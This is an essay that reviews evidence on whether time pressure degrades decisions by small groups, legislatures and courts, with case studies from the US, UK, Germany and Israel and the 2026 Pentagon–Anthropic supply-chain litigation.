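Kruglanski (2004), in *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness*, describes an experiment with Scouts in Tel Aviv who had to choose a site for their annual working camp, either an established kibbutz with swimming pools or a new desert settlement without indoor bathrooms. Most of them wanted the desert. The researchers had one member of each group argue for one site or the other. Members who argued for the established kibbutz early in the discussion kept the others' esteem, but those who did so near the deadline lost much of it. When the researchers postponed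 the deadline, late dissenters still lost esteem, but less.

The voting rule also matters. In a related experiment at the University of Maryland, students in a noisy room turned against a dissenter when the group had to reach consensus, but not when a majority could decide. The experiment used noise in place of a deadline, so it's only indirect evidence about haste. Still, a rushed group that needs everyone's agreement has more reason to resent the last holdout, who may know a fact the others don't.

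Under pressure, groups also let a few people dominate. For *Motivated cognition and group interaction* (1999), De Grada, Kruglanski and colleagues had students in Rome play managers dividing a bonus among employees. After half an hour, the researchers put 12 of the 24 four-person groups under time pressure. Those groups finished in another 20 minutes on average, compared with 36 for the rest, and made fewer friendly remarks relative to talk about the task. In *Autocracy bias in informal groups under need for closure* (2003), groups whose members had a strong need for closure gave more influence to people with a domineering style. Kruglanski reports that time pressure also concentrated the conversation on fewer members. This saves time and does little harm if the dominant members know most of what matters, but in a hidden profile they don't.

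Having to give reasons may counteract some of this loss. Kruglanski describes an experiment in which Donna Webster gave groups of three orange juice, with or without vodka, and asked them to choose among candidates for a student office. The more alcohol the groups had drunk, the less their members mentioned facts that only they knew, and the less often they found the best candidate. These differences disappeared in groups that expected to explain their choice to the experimenter on tape. Nobody was short of time, so the experiment would be worth repeating with a deadline. If the result held, expecting to explain a hurried decision would improve it before anyone had to review it.

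### Bargaining against the clock

Much of what legislatures do is bargaining, and time pressure can help bargainers reach a deal. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), which pooled earlier studies, found that high pressure made negotiators concede more and agreement more likely. The effect on their behaviour was stronger near the deadline and in simple negotiations, and weaker against an inflexible opponent.

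The agreements may be worse, though. *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (De Dreu, 2003) reports two experiments in which hurried negotiators relied more on stereotypes about the other side and were less likely to give up the mistaken belief that one side can gain only what the other loses. They also missed more trades in which each side gives way on the point it cares less about. For example, if one party to a bill cares mainly about when it takes effect and the other about which companies it covers, they could make such a trade, but only if they talk long enough to notice it.

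Unlike most negotiators in experiments, politicians answer to voters and parties. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* found that time pressure made people less competitive when they negotiated only for themselves, but that the effect depended on whether they had constituents. The issue under negotiation also matters. Across five studies with 1,377 participants, *Why do some people refuse to compromise their positions on politicized practices?* by Goyal, Savani and Morris linked a high need for closure to refusing compromise on issues such as abortion and gun ownership. A deadline that gets two students to agree on a price might make two political parties less willing to compromise.

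### Can student groups stand for parliaments?

Even the student experiments call for caution. In a 2015 study, psychologists repeated 100 published experiments. Fewer than half gave a significant result again, and the rate was lower in social psychology than in cognitive psychology. The tendency to dwell on shared facts has held up across some twenty publications, but it is smaller than researchers expected. It also tends to be weaker in discussions of under half an hour, which counts against the idea that short meetings cause it.

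*Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity*, a review of the research, concludes that time pressure generally increases speed but lowers quality. Bowman mentions two exceptions. In one study, mock juries reached decisions in much the same way under different time limits. In another, people sitting down held longer meetings than people standing up but didn't make better choices. Some discussion is wasted, and a group can cut it without making worse decisions.

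Whether time pressure helps a team depends partly on how the team is managed. Maruping, Venkatesh and colleagues (2015), in *Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion?*, studied 111 project teams and found that the effect of pressure on performance was nonlinear and varied with how actively leaders managed the team's time. Unexpected changes can also do harm. In two experiments, *Task context changes* found that teams did less creative work when the time available or the workload changed partway through. A committee that knows from the start that it has six weeks may do better than one that expects twelve and then loses six.

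*Gender diversity and team performance under time pressure* (2022), an experiment with 142 teams of four, found that time pressure hurt mixed-gender teams more than single-gender teams because it made members of the mixed teams withdraw. A legislature brings together people from different places and backgrounds partly because they know different things, so it could lose more under time pressure than a uniform group would.

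Professional training doesn't remove the tendency to dwell on shared information. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* describes an experiment in which doctors spent more time on facts they all knew and made less accurate diagnoses when they failed to pool the rest. Party loyalty adds another bias. Manata, Boster and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Effects of Partisan Bias at the Group Level of Analysis*, gave hidden-profile tasks to all-Republican and all-Democratic groups, which tended to decide in line with their party's ideology.

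Unlike the student groups, parliaments are protected by staff, written records and an opposition with a motive to bring up whatever the government would prefer to leave out. An opposition politician who annoys the majority near a deadline may even gain support among voters at home. But these protections need time to work, since staff have to read a bill before they can find its faults. Bowman's hurried students lost about eight minutes of conversation among three people, while a hurried parliament can also lose the weeks in which outsiders would have read the bill and told members what was wrong with it. None of these experiments measures that loss.

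## Do legislatures make worse law in a hurry?

Few people have studied how well a parliament's protections against error work when it hurries. Law professor David Miers told the inquiry behind the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) that it was "quite remarkable how little academic work there is" on hurried bills. Researchers have since counted drafting errors, measured how long laws are and how quickly they pass, and scored the analysis behind regulations, but a law can do well on all of these measures and still be bad.

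### Errors in the US Senate

When the US Congress finds a mistake in a printed bill or committee report, it can issue a corrected version with a small black star on the title page. *Legislative Error and the "Politics of Haste"* (Lewallen, 2016) used these "star prints" to measure drafting errors in the Senate from 1981 to 2012. The errors were linked to one party controlling both chambers, a new majority party, inexperienced committee members and the committee's workload. In a later summary of the research, Lewallen estimated that one-party control of both chambers raises the odds of an error by about 10 percent. Errors also became more common when Congress cut the budget of the office that helps senators turn policies into legal text.

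None of these factors is speed itself. Workload comes closest, because it creates time pressure. A party that controls both chambers may hurry because it expects to lose one of them at the next election. But more of its mistakes may also reach print because a weaker opposition catches fewer of them. Star prints show only the errors that somebody noticed and fixed, so a committee in a great hurry could appear careful because it left its mistakes uncorrected.

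Small drafting errors can matter a lot. Lewallen mentions a 2013 proposal in the House of Representatives that would have funded the federal government with $967 million instead of $967 billion. A year earlier, a bill to freeze new regulations until unemployment fell below six percent referred to the "employment" rate, and the motion to correct it also contained a typo.

Members caught those mistakes, but one in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, became law. Read literally, a phrase in it denied insurance subsidies to people in states that had not set up their own insurance marketplace. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in *King v. Burwell* that they could keep the subsidies. A congressional staffer blamed "the rushed way a law was passed", yet Congress had spent most of a year on the reform. It skipped the last step, in which negotiators from the two chambers normally merge and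 tidy their versions, because the Democrats had lost the Senate seat they needed to get a merged bill past a filibuster. The total time a bill takes may therefore matter less than which step legislators skip when they hurry.

### Short horizons and crises

*From Weber to Kafka* (Gratton, Guiso and colleagues, 2021) offers a theory of why politicians pass too many laws. Where the bureaucracy works badly, it is hard to tell what a law has achieved, so an incompetent politician can build a reputation as a reformer by passing many laws. The extra laws make the bureaucracy work worse, which makes the next law harder to judge. A brief period of political instability can start this cycle, because politicians who may soon lose office want the credit now.

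The theory fits what happened in Italy, where Gratton and colleagues found significantly more poor-quality legislation and a less efficient bureaucracy after instability surged in the early 1990s. Bocconi University stresses in its account of the research that even temporary instability can cause a long decline. Claudio Michelacci, one of the four economists, told the American Economic Association that politicians who feel they are always campaigning pass laws "just to give the impression that they are fixing problems". He gave Angela Merkel as his example of a politician with a long horizon.

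But a government with a short political horizon could still spend months debating a law that exists only for show. Italy's old parties also collapsed and its voting rules changed in those years, so it is hard to know how much of the decline came from shorter horizons. The mechanism is still worrying if AI causes a new public alarm every few months. Each alarm would give politicians an occasion to pass a law, and the same officials would have to carry out both the useful laws and the useless ones.

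Crises seem to speed up lawmaking. In the dissertation *Patterns of Lawmaking*, Laer studied 11,584 laws that Congress passed over more than four decades and found that those passed during crises were longer and went through faster. If a bill is 50% longer and passes in half the time, for example, legislators have a third of the usual time for each page.

Laer thinks legislators lengthen these bills by adding projects for their own constituencies to something that is almost certain to pass. Most interest groups can't keep up and only react, although a few coalitions secure benefits for themselves. Legislators and officials also have reasons to leave the details to government agencies, so a legislature can lose part of a decision to those agencies by passing a law. Speed and length don't measure a law's quality, though, and a crisis law may be long because the crisis has many parts.

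### Rushed regulations

The rules that US government agencies write provide a better test of haste. "Midnight regulations" are rules that an outgoing administration finishes between the election and the inauguration of the next president. Some take years to write, despite their bad reputation. The Mercatus Center's *Three Facts about Midnight Regulations* separates the rushed ones from the rest, using the think tank's own scores for how thorough and transparent the supporting analysis was.

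In 2008 the Bush administration proposed 29 major rules that required or prohibited something. It proposed about seven of them after 1 June and finished them before leaving office, and their analysis was weaker than that of the rules it finished before the election. About six more were finished equally late but had started earlier. Their analysis was slightly better than that of the rushed rules, but still weaker than that of the rules finished before the election. The Obama administration proposed 14 such rules in 2012, half of them after 1 June, and the late starters again had weaker analysis. Another 26 rules had started earlier and were still unfinished on election day, but their analysis was about as thorough as that of rules finished by then.

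This suggests that a short preparation time does more harm than a late finish. The numbers are small, and the scores rate the analysis, so they don't show whether the rules worked. One of Mercatus's own examples also suggests a different explanation, that officials who have already decided may produce a poor analysis however long they have. A rushed 2008 rule made federal contractors check their workers' right to work through an electronic system. Its analysis gave no estimate of benefits, considered no serious alternatives, and read as if someone had written it to support a decision already made.

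### How Britain hurries a bill

A British bill goes through the same stages in the House of Commons and the House of Lords, starting in either. First reading is a formality. Members debate the bill's principle at second reading, examine it line by line in committee, consider further amendments at report stage and review it a final time at third reading. The Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation* gives the usual intervals between stages.

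| Interval | House of Commons | House of Lords |
|---|---|---|
| First to second reading | Two weeks | Two weekends |
| Second reading to committee | A week to ten days | 14 days |
| Committee to report | One week | 14 days |
| Report to third reading | None | Three sitting days |

These intervals add up to roughly ten weeks, and fast-tracking can eliminate some of them. According to the House of Lords Library, Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act, which restricted civil liberties during the pandemic, in six days in March 2020. On 29 December that year, the government published the bill to implement its trade agreement with the EU, and both Houses passed it the next day.

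The government controls the timetable in the Commons and needs only a majority to shorten it. It has no built-in majority in the Lords, where a rule from 1715 forbids taking two stages of a bill on the same day. The government has to persuade the Lords to suspend that rule, which gives an unelected chamber some power to make ministers explain the rush.

The Constitution Committee counted more than 30 fast-tracked bills in the twenty years before 2009, which Miers put at under five percent of the total. The largest group concerned Northern Ireland, where governments often needed a law quickly to carry out a political deal. Others fixed errors, responded to court rulings or dealt with terrorism and failing banks. Ministers sometimes have worse reasons. The Institute for Government cites the committee's example of the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which ministers hurried through to look decisive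 after dogs attacked several children.

The committee recommended that the minister responsible for a fast-tracked bill justify the hurry to the Lords in person, and that the bill's explanatory notes give the reasons. It also wanted a presumption that a fast-tracked law would have a sunset clause and that Parliament would review how it had worked. The government agreed to justify its haste but said it would decide on sunset clauses case by case. In 2019 the committee welcomed a new requirement, in the government's guide to making laws, to justify fast-tracking, but called routine fast-tracking for Northern Ireland "unacceptable". The Institute for Government reports that there has been no comprehensive reform since.

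### Two laws made in days

The Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 had both a sunset clause and a review. In April 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies store records of who contacted whom, when and from where. The British government feared that companies would start deleting the records, which the police used in investigations. It took three months to announce a replacement, then gave Parliament about a week to pass it. The bill went through all its Commons stages on 15 July and became law on the 17th.

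Two members of Parliament, David Davis and Tom Watson, challenged the Act. In July 2015 the High Court ruled that its rules on storing the records broke EU law, because they did not limit access to cases of serious crime or require a court or independent body to approve it. The judges remarked that hurried laws are more prone to error, and gave Parliament until March 2016 to pass a better one. The government appealed, and the Court of Appeal did not settle the case until January 2018, about a year after the Act expired at the end of 2016.

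Haste may not have caused the fault. The Act mostly continued an existing system that ministers wanted to keep. Its replacement, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, had a published draft, several committee inquiries and almost nine months in Parliament, but in April 2018 the High Court found its rules on storing records unlawful for the same two reasons. Parliament had plenty of time to fix the problem and didn't, presumably because most members preferred the policy as it was. The earlier Act's sunset clause did make ministers come back and argue for their powers at length, which they might otherwise have avoided.

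The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 passed even faster, and the case for hurry was stronger. British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, said its Scunthorpe works were losing about £700,000 a day. Jingye had stopped buying enough raw material to keep the two blast furnaces running, and a furnace that cools with iron inside may never work again. The government recalled Parliament for Saturday 12 April, and the bill became law that evening. The Act lets ministers order a steelmaker to keep its equipment running, and lets them take over the site if the company refuses. Officials entered the site at once, raw materials arrived in time, and British Steel dropped its plans for redundancies later that month.

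If Parliament had waited two months, the furnaces would have gone cold, and that would have settled the question by default. The fast law kept a choice open, and Parliament could debate later who would pay for the losses and whether Scunthorpe should go on making steel in this way. But the Act has no sunset clause, so the powers remain until Parliament repeals them. In May the committee published a report on the episode, *Fast-track legislation and the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*.

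### Germany's heating law

British courts don't strike down an Act for being passed too quickly. But in July 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court stopped a vote before it took place.

According to Terra Daily, the bill required new heating systems in buildings to run on at least 65 percent renewable energy, which many Germans thought costly and bureaucratic. The three governing parties also disagreed about it. When the cabinet approved the draft on 19 April, the finance minister put on record that the parties expected to change it in parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Preliminary injunction as to legislative proceedings* (2023) describes what followed.

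The Bundestag, the lower house, held its first reading on 15 June. By then the coalition had published only a two-page list of changes it wanted to discuss. Experts testified on 21 June, mainly about the original draft. On Friday 30 June, the economics ministry sent the committee a 94-page comparison of the old and new texts with 14 pages of explanation. The experts had a weekend with the new text before a second hearing on Monday. The coalition formally submitted its amendments on Tuesday afternoon. The final vote was due on Friday 7 July, so members had one week with the new text.

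Thomas Heilmann, a member of the opposition Christian Democrats (CDU), complained that this violated his right to take part in deliberation. He asked the court to forbid the vote until members had had the essential text for 14 days. On 5 July the judges, by five votes to two, barred the vote for that week but did not adopt the 14-day rule. They reasoned that members must have time to process information as well as receive it. The parliamentary majority may set the timetable, but the judges saw support for the view that it can't disregard members' rights without objective reasons.

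The court could not examine the complaint properly in two days, so it compared the two mistakes it might make. If it stopped the vote and Heilmann later lost, the Bundestag would be delayed but could still pass the law in time for its start date of 1 January 2024. If it allowed the vote and Heilmann later won, he would have permanently lost his chance to deliberate. The court stopped the vote because that mistake could be undone. *Significantly Compressed Timeframe of Legislative Proceedings May Violate Parliamentarians' Right to Deliberation* (2023), a note on the case, calls the decision unprecedented.

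The Bundestag passed the law in September without changing the July text. Members and the public had two more months to study it, but the coalition had already made its bargain and did not want to reopen it. This is about as close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some bodies and not others, as there is on this subject. But it is only one case, and the coalition might have used the time differently if it had known in June that it would have until September.

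The court took three years to decide the main case. On 23 July 2026 it unanimously dismissed Heilmann's complaint as inadmissible. According to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Heizungsgesetz-Urteil* (2026), the presiding judge, Ann-Katrin Kaufhold, said that the constitution limits how far parliament may speed up its procedure but sets no numerical limit. The main test is whether members could exchange arguments and counterarguments on a shared basis, which speed can affect. Heilmann had not given solid evidence that the government withheld from him information that other members had.

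Kaufhold acknowledged that the result might seem surprising after the 2023 injunction. To win that injunction, Heilmann had only needed to show that he had been unable to take part properly before he went to court. In the main case, the judges looked at the whole legislative procedure, including the two months the injunction had added, so Heilmann's first victory may have weakened his second claim.

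Rath (2026), in *Urteil zum Heizungsgesetz*, complained that the court had raised expectations and then failed to meet them. A fixed minimum period would have been easy to enforce, and a majority would have known in advance if it was breaking the rule. But the rule would also have applied to a bill like the one for Scunthorpe unless the judges made an exception for emergencies. A majority could then have argued that its own bill was an emergency. The court's test avoids that problem, but members must guess how much haste is too much, and they may wait years for an answer.

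By the time of the judgment, a new government led by the CDU had replaced the heating law, also in a hurry. The Left party went to court to delay the vote on the new bill because the government had not answered its questions about the effect on the climate and the supply of biogas. The court dismissed the complaint on 9 July 2026 because the party had not first told those it was suing that it thought they had violated its rights, the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Bundesverfassungsgericht* reports. The same day the court let a vote on health insurance go ahead, according to n-tv's *Bundesverfassungsgericht erlaubt Abstimmungen zu Kassenreform und Heizungsgesetz* (2026).

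The Bundestag passed the new law, the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Gebäudeenergiegesetzes* (2026), on 10 July and adopted a resolution with it declaring the old one abolished. The new act is dated 23 July 2026, the day Heilmann lost his complaint, which the CDU and its Bavarian sister party had supported while in opposition. Parties seem to value time for deliberation most when they are about to lose a vote.

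### Israel's apartment tax

Israel's Supreme Court has gone further than the German court. In December 2016 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, passed a tax on people whose shares in apartments added up to 2.49 apartments or more. According to Versa's *Quintinsky v. Knesset*, owners could choose two apartments to exempt, and the tax on each of the others was one percent of a set amount. The tax was part of a large package that accompanied the budget. The constitutional law blog I-CONnect associates such packages with poor drafting and too little time for scrutiny.

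Opponents of the tax went to court. The Jerusalem Post reported that on 1 March 2017 the judges issued a temporary order and told the Knesset to explain itself. At a hearing in May, the Knesset admitted that passing the tax so quickly had been problematic. The judges suggested sending it back to committee, though Harkov (2017), in *Naor*, thought it unclear whether it would get a majority a second time.

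On 6 August the court annulled the tax, with one of five judges dissenting. Shpak (2017), in *The Israeli Arrangements Law Should Concern Us All*, gives the reason: members had not had the chance to hold a proper discussion and form an informed position. A later law article, *Quantinsky v. the Knesset in the Matter of the Third Apartment Tax*, describes it as the first case to invalidate a law because of defects in the legislative process. (It also asks whether the decision was an unjustified departure from earlier rulings.)

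The German and Israeli courts ask nearly the same question, whether members could understand and debate what they were voting on. They ruled differently largely because of what had happened beforehand. The German judges had already given the Bundestag two more months, and Heilmann could not show that anyone had kept information from him. Nobody had stopped the Israeli vote, and the Knesset conceded that something had gone wrong.

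When a court annuls a law because it was rushed, the legislature can still adopt the policy. The day after the ruling, finance minister Moshe Kahlon announced that the Knesset would try again, and coalition leaders agreed to prepare the bill during the recess (Harkov, 2017, *Kahlon to re-legislate third apartment tax after High Court blow*). The court left the decision with elected politicians but made them vote again with more information. This remedy works for a tax because the state can refund the money. It would help much less with a law that allowed a company to publish the weights of a dangerous AI model.

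### Comparing urgent laws with ordinary ones

A simple comparison of fast and slow laws would mislead, because it could make haste look either more or less harmful than it is. Many fast laws deal with emergencies, where any law is likely to have flaws, and a bad result may come from the emergency rather than the haste. Others pass quickly because hardly anyone objects. The constitutional lawyer Anthony Bradley told the Lords committee that some bills go through fast because no sensible politician would want to spend time on them. Good results from those bills wouldn't show that Parliament could safely rush a controversial one.

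Deadlines can also produce agreement that more time would not. When a British general election approaches, unfinished bills die unless the parties agree to pass them in the last few days. In 2017 the parties dropped more than half the clauses of a finance bill, removing what they disagreed about so that the rest could pass. In 2024 eight bills became law within two sitting days, but ten others fell, according to the Institute for Government. One of the ten was a tobacco and vaping bill that had support from both main parties, and the next government had to take it up again.

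Legislatures probably do make somewhat worse law in a hurry, mainly when haste leaves out the people or the step that would have caught a mistake. The most direct evidence is the rushed American regulations, though agencies wrote those, not legislatures. More time helps less when the majority has already made up its mind, as with the heating law and Britain's second attempt at data retention. A parliament facing a sudden AI problem may therefore gain more from keeping its drafting office fully staffed and letting opponents see the text early than from adding a few weeks of debate at the end.

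## Do courts decide worse when time is short?

Courts review the hurried work of legislatures and governments, but they also face time pressure from heavy caseloads and deadlines. The effects of heavy caseloads are easier to study than those of deadlines, because courts record how many cases they have, and that number sometimes rises for reasons unrelated to the judges.

### A flood of immigration appeals

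In February 2002 the US attorney general, John Ashcroft, promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals, the part of the Justice Department that reviews deportation orders. The board soon let one member instead of three decide most cases, often without giving reasons. It upheld more deportations, and more people took their cases to the federal appeals courts, which left the judges there with more work.

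In *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011), the law professor Bert Huang used this surge as a natural experiment. Each regional appeals court, or circuit, covers several states. Most of the new cases went to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. Their caseloads rose by more than 40 percent, while those of the other circuits changed little. Congress created no new judgeships, so Huang could compare outcomes in the two busier circuits with those elsewhere.

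Huang studied civil appeals, on subjects such as contracts, copyright and civil rights, rather than the immigration cases themselves. The board's faster procedure had changed what the immigration cases were like, so a change in how often they succeeded might not reflect a change in how judges decided. Civil appeals came from the district courts, where trials take place, whereas immigration cases went straight from the board to the appeals courts. The surge was therefore unlikely to affect civil appeals except by taking up the appeals courts' time. Huang left out criminal and prisoners' cases because the law on them was changing in the same years.

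Between 1999 and 2001, the Second Circuit overturned at least part of the lower court's decision in about 10 percent of civil appeals, and the Ninth Circuit did so in about 13 percent. Huang estimates that three years into the surge, the extra cases had lowered the rate by about four percentage points in each circuit, which means that roughly 40 of every 1,000 people who appealed lost when they would have won something in quieter times. Rates in the other circuits stayed fairly level. The rate also fell when Huang left out cases involving the federal government, whose own lawyers may have been overloaded.

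The Second Circuit had already been through something similar by early 1998, when five of its 13 seats were vacant because the Senate was not confirming new judges. Reversals fell as the vacancies built up, then recovered after the Senate filled four of the seats later that year. Politics can't easily explain both the fall and the recovery, because the departures and the new appointments each raised the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents.

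### What fewer reversals mean

A court that overturns fewer decisions isn't necessarily making more mistakes. Appeals judges have a better chance of being right than trial judges partly because they have more time to think. If they lose that time, deferring to the trial judge may be sensible. Huang suggests that forcing overloaded judges to search harder for errors could lead them to introduce new ones.

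Even so, people who appealed were getting a weaker check than they were legally entitled to. The circuits had not announced any general change in how strictly they reviewed lower courts. The Supreme Court looks for disagreements in the circuits' written opinions, so it would have had trouble noticing a change that appeared only in the results. Litigants don't seem to have noticed either, since the number of civil appeals fell at the same slow pace as elsewhere.

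In 2016 the legal scholar Shay Lavie studied the same surge with a different statistical method. Lavie concluded that decisions had got worse in the Second Circuit, where the reversal rate fell by 1.3 percentage points, but not in the Ninth. Lavie's explanation is that the Second Circuit kept its tradition of hearing oral argument in nearly every case, so its judges had to save time on the decisions themselves, while the Ninth Circuit was more flexible about procedure. If Lavie is right, a court under pressure that protects one step of its deliberation may weaken another.

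In *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation* (2017), Jon Newman, a judge on the Second Circuit, accepts the figure but denies that it shows worse decisions. He argues that a slight change in the mix of cases could explain such a small fall. He adds that reversals don't always take longer to write, since one good argument can be enough to overturn a decision, while a judge who upholds it has to answer all the loser's main points. Newman also objects that Lavie did not name a single decision that the court should have overturned. Newman was defending his own court, but this complaint is fair and applies to Huang's study too, because reversal rates can't show which cases came out wrong.

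Newman's workload figures also cast some doubt on Huang's finding. Filings in the Second Circuit rose by 66 percent between 2001 and 2005, but the number of cases that panels of judges considered rose by only about 16 percent. A four-point fall in the reversal rate seems large for so small an increase in the judges' work, unless much of the strain fell on the staff who prepare cases. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog questions both studies because reversal rates vary so much from year to year. It cites the Second Circuit's rate for civil cases, which went from under 3 percent to over 11 percent during 2005.

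In April 2026, Howell re-examined Huang's result in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* and got the same estimates from the same official records. But in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, the number of civil reversals in the Second Circuit stayed flat throughout. Howell attributes this to the database, which has nearly all the opinions that set precedents but far fewer of the others. Judges may instead have kept up their scrutiny in cases important enough to set a precedent and relaxed it in the rest.

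The fall in reversals is therefore probably real, though its size depends on the method. To tell whether the decisions got worse, researchers would need more evidence, such as rulings from a second group of judges who reread a sample of the cases without knowing the outcomes.

### Giving judges more time

If crowding makes judges overturn fewer decisions, relieving it should make them overturn more. Howell tested this with over 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts, some of which had gained judges between 1970 and 2024. Each added judgeship was associated with a rise in the reversal rate of 0.5 percentage points in the paper's text, but 0.3 in its table. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Using the larger one, the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.3.

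Only four of the courts gained four or more judges at once, so this was a weak test. New judges may also rule differently from their colleagues regardless of workload. Howell found a slightly stronger hint in the Ninth Circuit. In 1979 it set up a separate panel for bankruptcy appeals, which reduced its other judges' workload. One analysis found that the reversal rate in the remaining cases rose by 1.5 percentage points, but another found no reliable change.

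### Queues and deadlines

A court with too many cases can make people wait. By Newman's figures, the Second Circuit had 312 appeals from government agencies pending at the start of 2002 and 4,924 at the end of 2004, almost all of them about immigration. Huang and Lavie therefore measured the effects of crowding after delay had already eased it. A long wait can be hard on someone facing deportation, but it gives judges more time for each ruling. Judges can't put off a ruling past the date when it becomes useless.

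Courts sometimes respond to heavy caseloads by setting their own deadlines. Huang cites the judge Richard Posner's account of meetings at which appeals judges had to explain every overdue opinion, such as one more than 90 days old. Posner warned that judges who think they are rated only on speed will work faster, and that their decisions may get considerably worse.

AI could put courts under both kinds of time pressure. Large numbers of machine-written lawsuits would crowd the courts much as the immigration appeals did, and judges could let some of them wait. But if a government suddenly banned an AI system, the company might lose its customers before a court reached the case. We can learn little from Huang's study about how well judges decide cases that urgent.

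### Ruling without a full hearing

The US Supreme Court can decide quickly by skipping parts of its full procedure. In a full case, both sides file detailed written arguments, the justices question the lawyers in public, and the Court usually explains its ruling in a signed opinion. It now hears fewer than 70 such cases a term. People often call the rest of its decisions the "shadow docket". This includes the emergency docket, on which parties ask the Court to pause a lower court's order or a government policy while the case continues. The justices usually rule on short written filings without argument, and they may give no reasons. The shadow docket also includes summary reversals, in which the Court overturns a lower court's decision without full briefing or argument.

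Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni (2025), in *Reviewing fast or slow*, built a mathematical model of summary reversals, in which a higher court overturns a ruling without a full review. Each police search in the model has a level of intrusiveness from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The Supreme Court would forbid any search above a point H. A lower court may agree or may want to forbid some milder searches too, and both kinds of lower court dislike being reversed. The Supreme Court sees the lower court's ruling but doesn't know the facts or which kind of lower court it is dealing with. It can spend the effort on a full review and learn the facts, overturn the ruling without learning them, or let the ruling stand.

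Suppose that H is ⅔, that half the lower courts agree with the Supreme Court, and that the other half would forbid every search. If they all ruled as they liked, half the rulings against the police would be wrong by the Supreme Court's standard. The wrong rulings would also be further from the line, on average, than the right ones. So the Court would do better to overturn every ruling against the police without reading it than to let them all stand.

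The strict courts can avoid this by giving way on the mildest searches. Let p be the chance that a lower court agrees with the Supreme Court. If courts that agree forbid searches above the point a, and strict courts forbid them above the point m, the Supreme Court is willing to let an unread ruling against the police stand only if

p(a − H)² + (1 − p)(H − m)² ≤ (1 − H)².

With the numbers above and a equal to H, m has to be at least about 0.2, so the strict courts must allow the mildest fifth of searches. The threat of quick reversal has made them follow the Supreme Court's wishes more closely, without the Court having to read any more cases.

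But the threat of quick reversal also affects judges who agree with the Supreme Court. Suppose such a judge faces a search at 0.7, which both courts would forbid. A ruling against the police would look suspicious to the Supreme Court, which might overturn it without reading it, so the judge may let the search stand. Hirsch and colleagues call this pandering. In their model, it occurs whenever the Supreme Court uses quick reversal at all.

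Quick reversal still helps the Supreme Court if full review is burdensome enough, as it may be for a very busy court. When full review is easy, the option can leave the Court worse off, especially if its own views are moderate and those of the strict courts are extreme. Lower courts' rulings then reveal more about the facts, and full review adds less. The Court can't easily solve this by promising restraint, because once a suspicious ruling arrives, that judge has already decided not to pander and the Court has no immediate reason to hold back. A rule or custom that limited quick reversals might therefore help the Court itself.

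This is a theory, not evidence about real judges, and it measures success by what the Supreme Court wants, which may not be what the law requires. It also leaves out emergency orders, which are temporary. But judges who expect the Supreme Court to pause their orders within days could pander in a similar way. They might let a government policy go ahead that they would find unlawful, as would the Supreme Court after a full hearing.

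### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Courts also check governments that act fast. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree, and it refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On the 27th President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. He made a formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

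The Pentagon based the label on two laws, which led to cases in two courts. Rita Lin, a district judge in San Francisco, heard the challenge to the president's ban and to the label under the narrower law. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review the label under the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchases.

| Date in 2026 | Ruling | What had already taken effect |
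|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the president's ban and the label under the narrower law | Trump had told agencies 27 days earlier to stop using Claude |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to pause the label under the 2018 law | Contractors could not use Claude on defence contracts |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the government acted unlawfully | Six months had passed since the ban, though Lin's temporary order had covered five of them |
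| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the label under the 2018 law, by two votes to one | The 180 days for removing Claude had run out on 2 September |

Both courts moved fast by their usual standards. Anthropic sued in California on 9 March, according to the Daily Journal, and Lin issued the temporary order 17 days later. In April the D.C. Circuit promised to hurry because the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The court heard the case on 19 May but took another four months to rule.

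The final rulings don't directly contradict each other on the law. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, and held that the 2018 act covers more. But the two courts disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, and the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the official record behind the decision "slim". The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

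The two courts also treated the government's haste differently. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer said the Pentagon had chosen the label over a milder measure because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon had also cited urgency as a reason to skip advance notice. Lin held that the Constitution required the government to hear Anthropic first, but the D.C. Circuit held that the need for speed allowed a hearing afterwards. It added that the missing notice had done no harm, because Anthropic later sent its objections and Hegseth rejected them on 3 June.

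The D.C. Circuit's view makes sense if a supplier really is about to sabotage a military system, since a warning could help the saboteur. But an objection is probably less likely to succeed once an official has publicly committed to a decision. And if a hearing afterward always makes up for the lack of one beforehand, officials have little reason to give notice when they can claim urgency.

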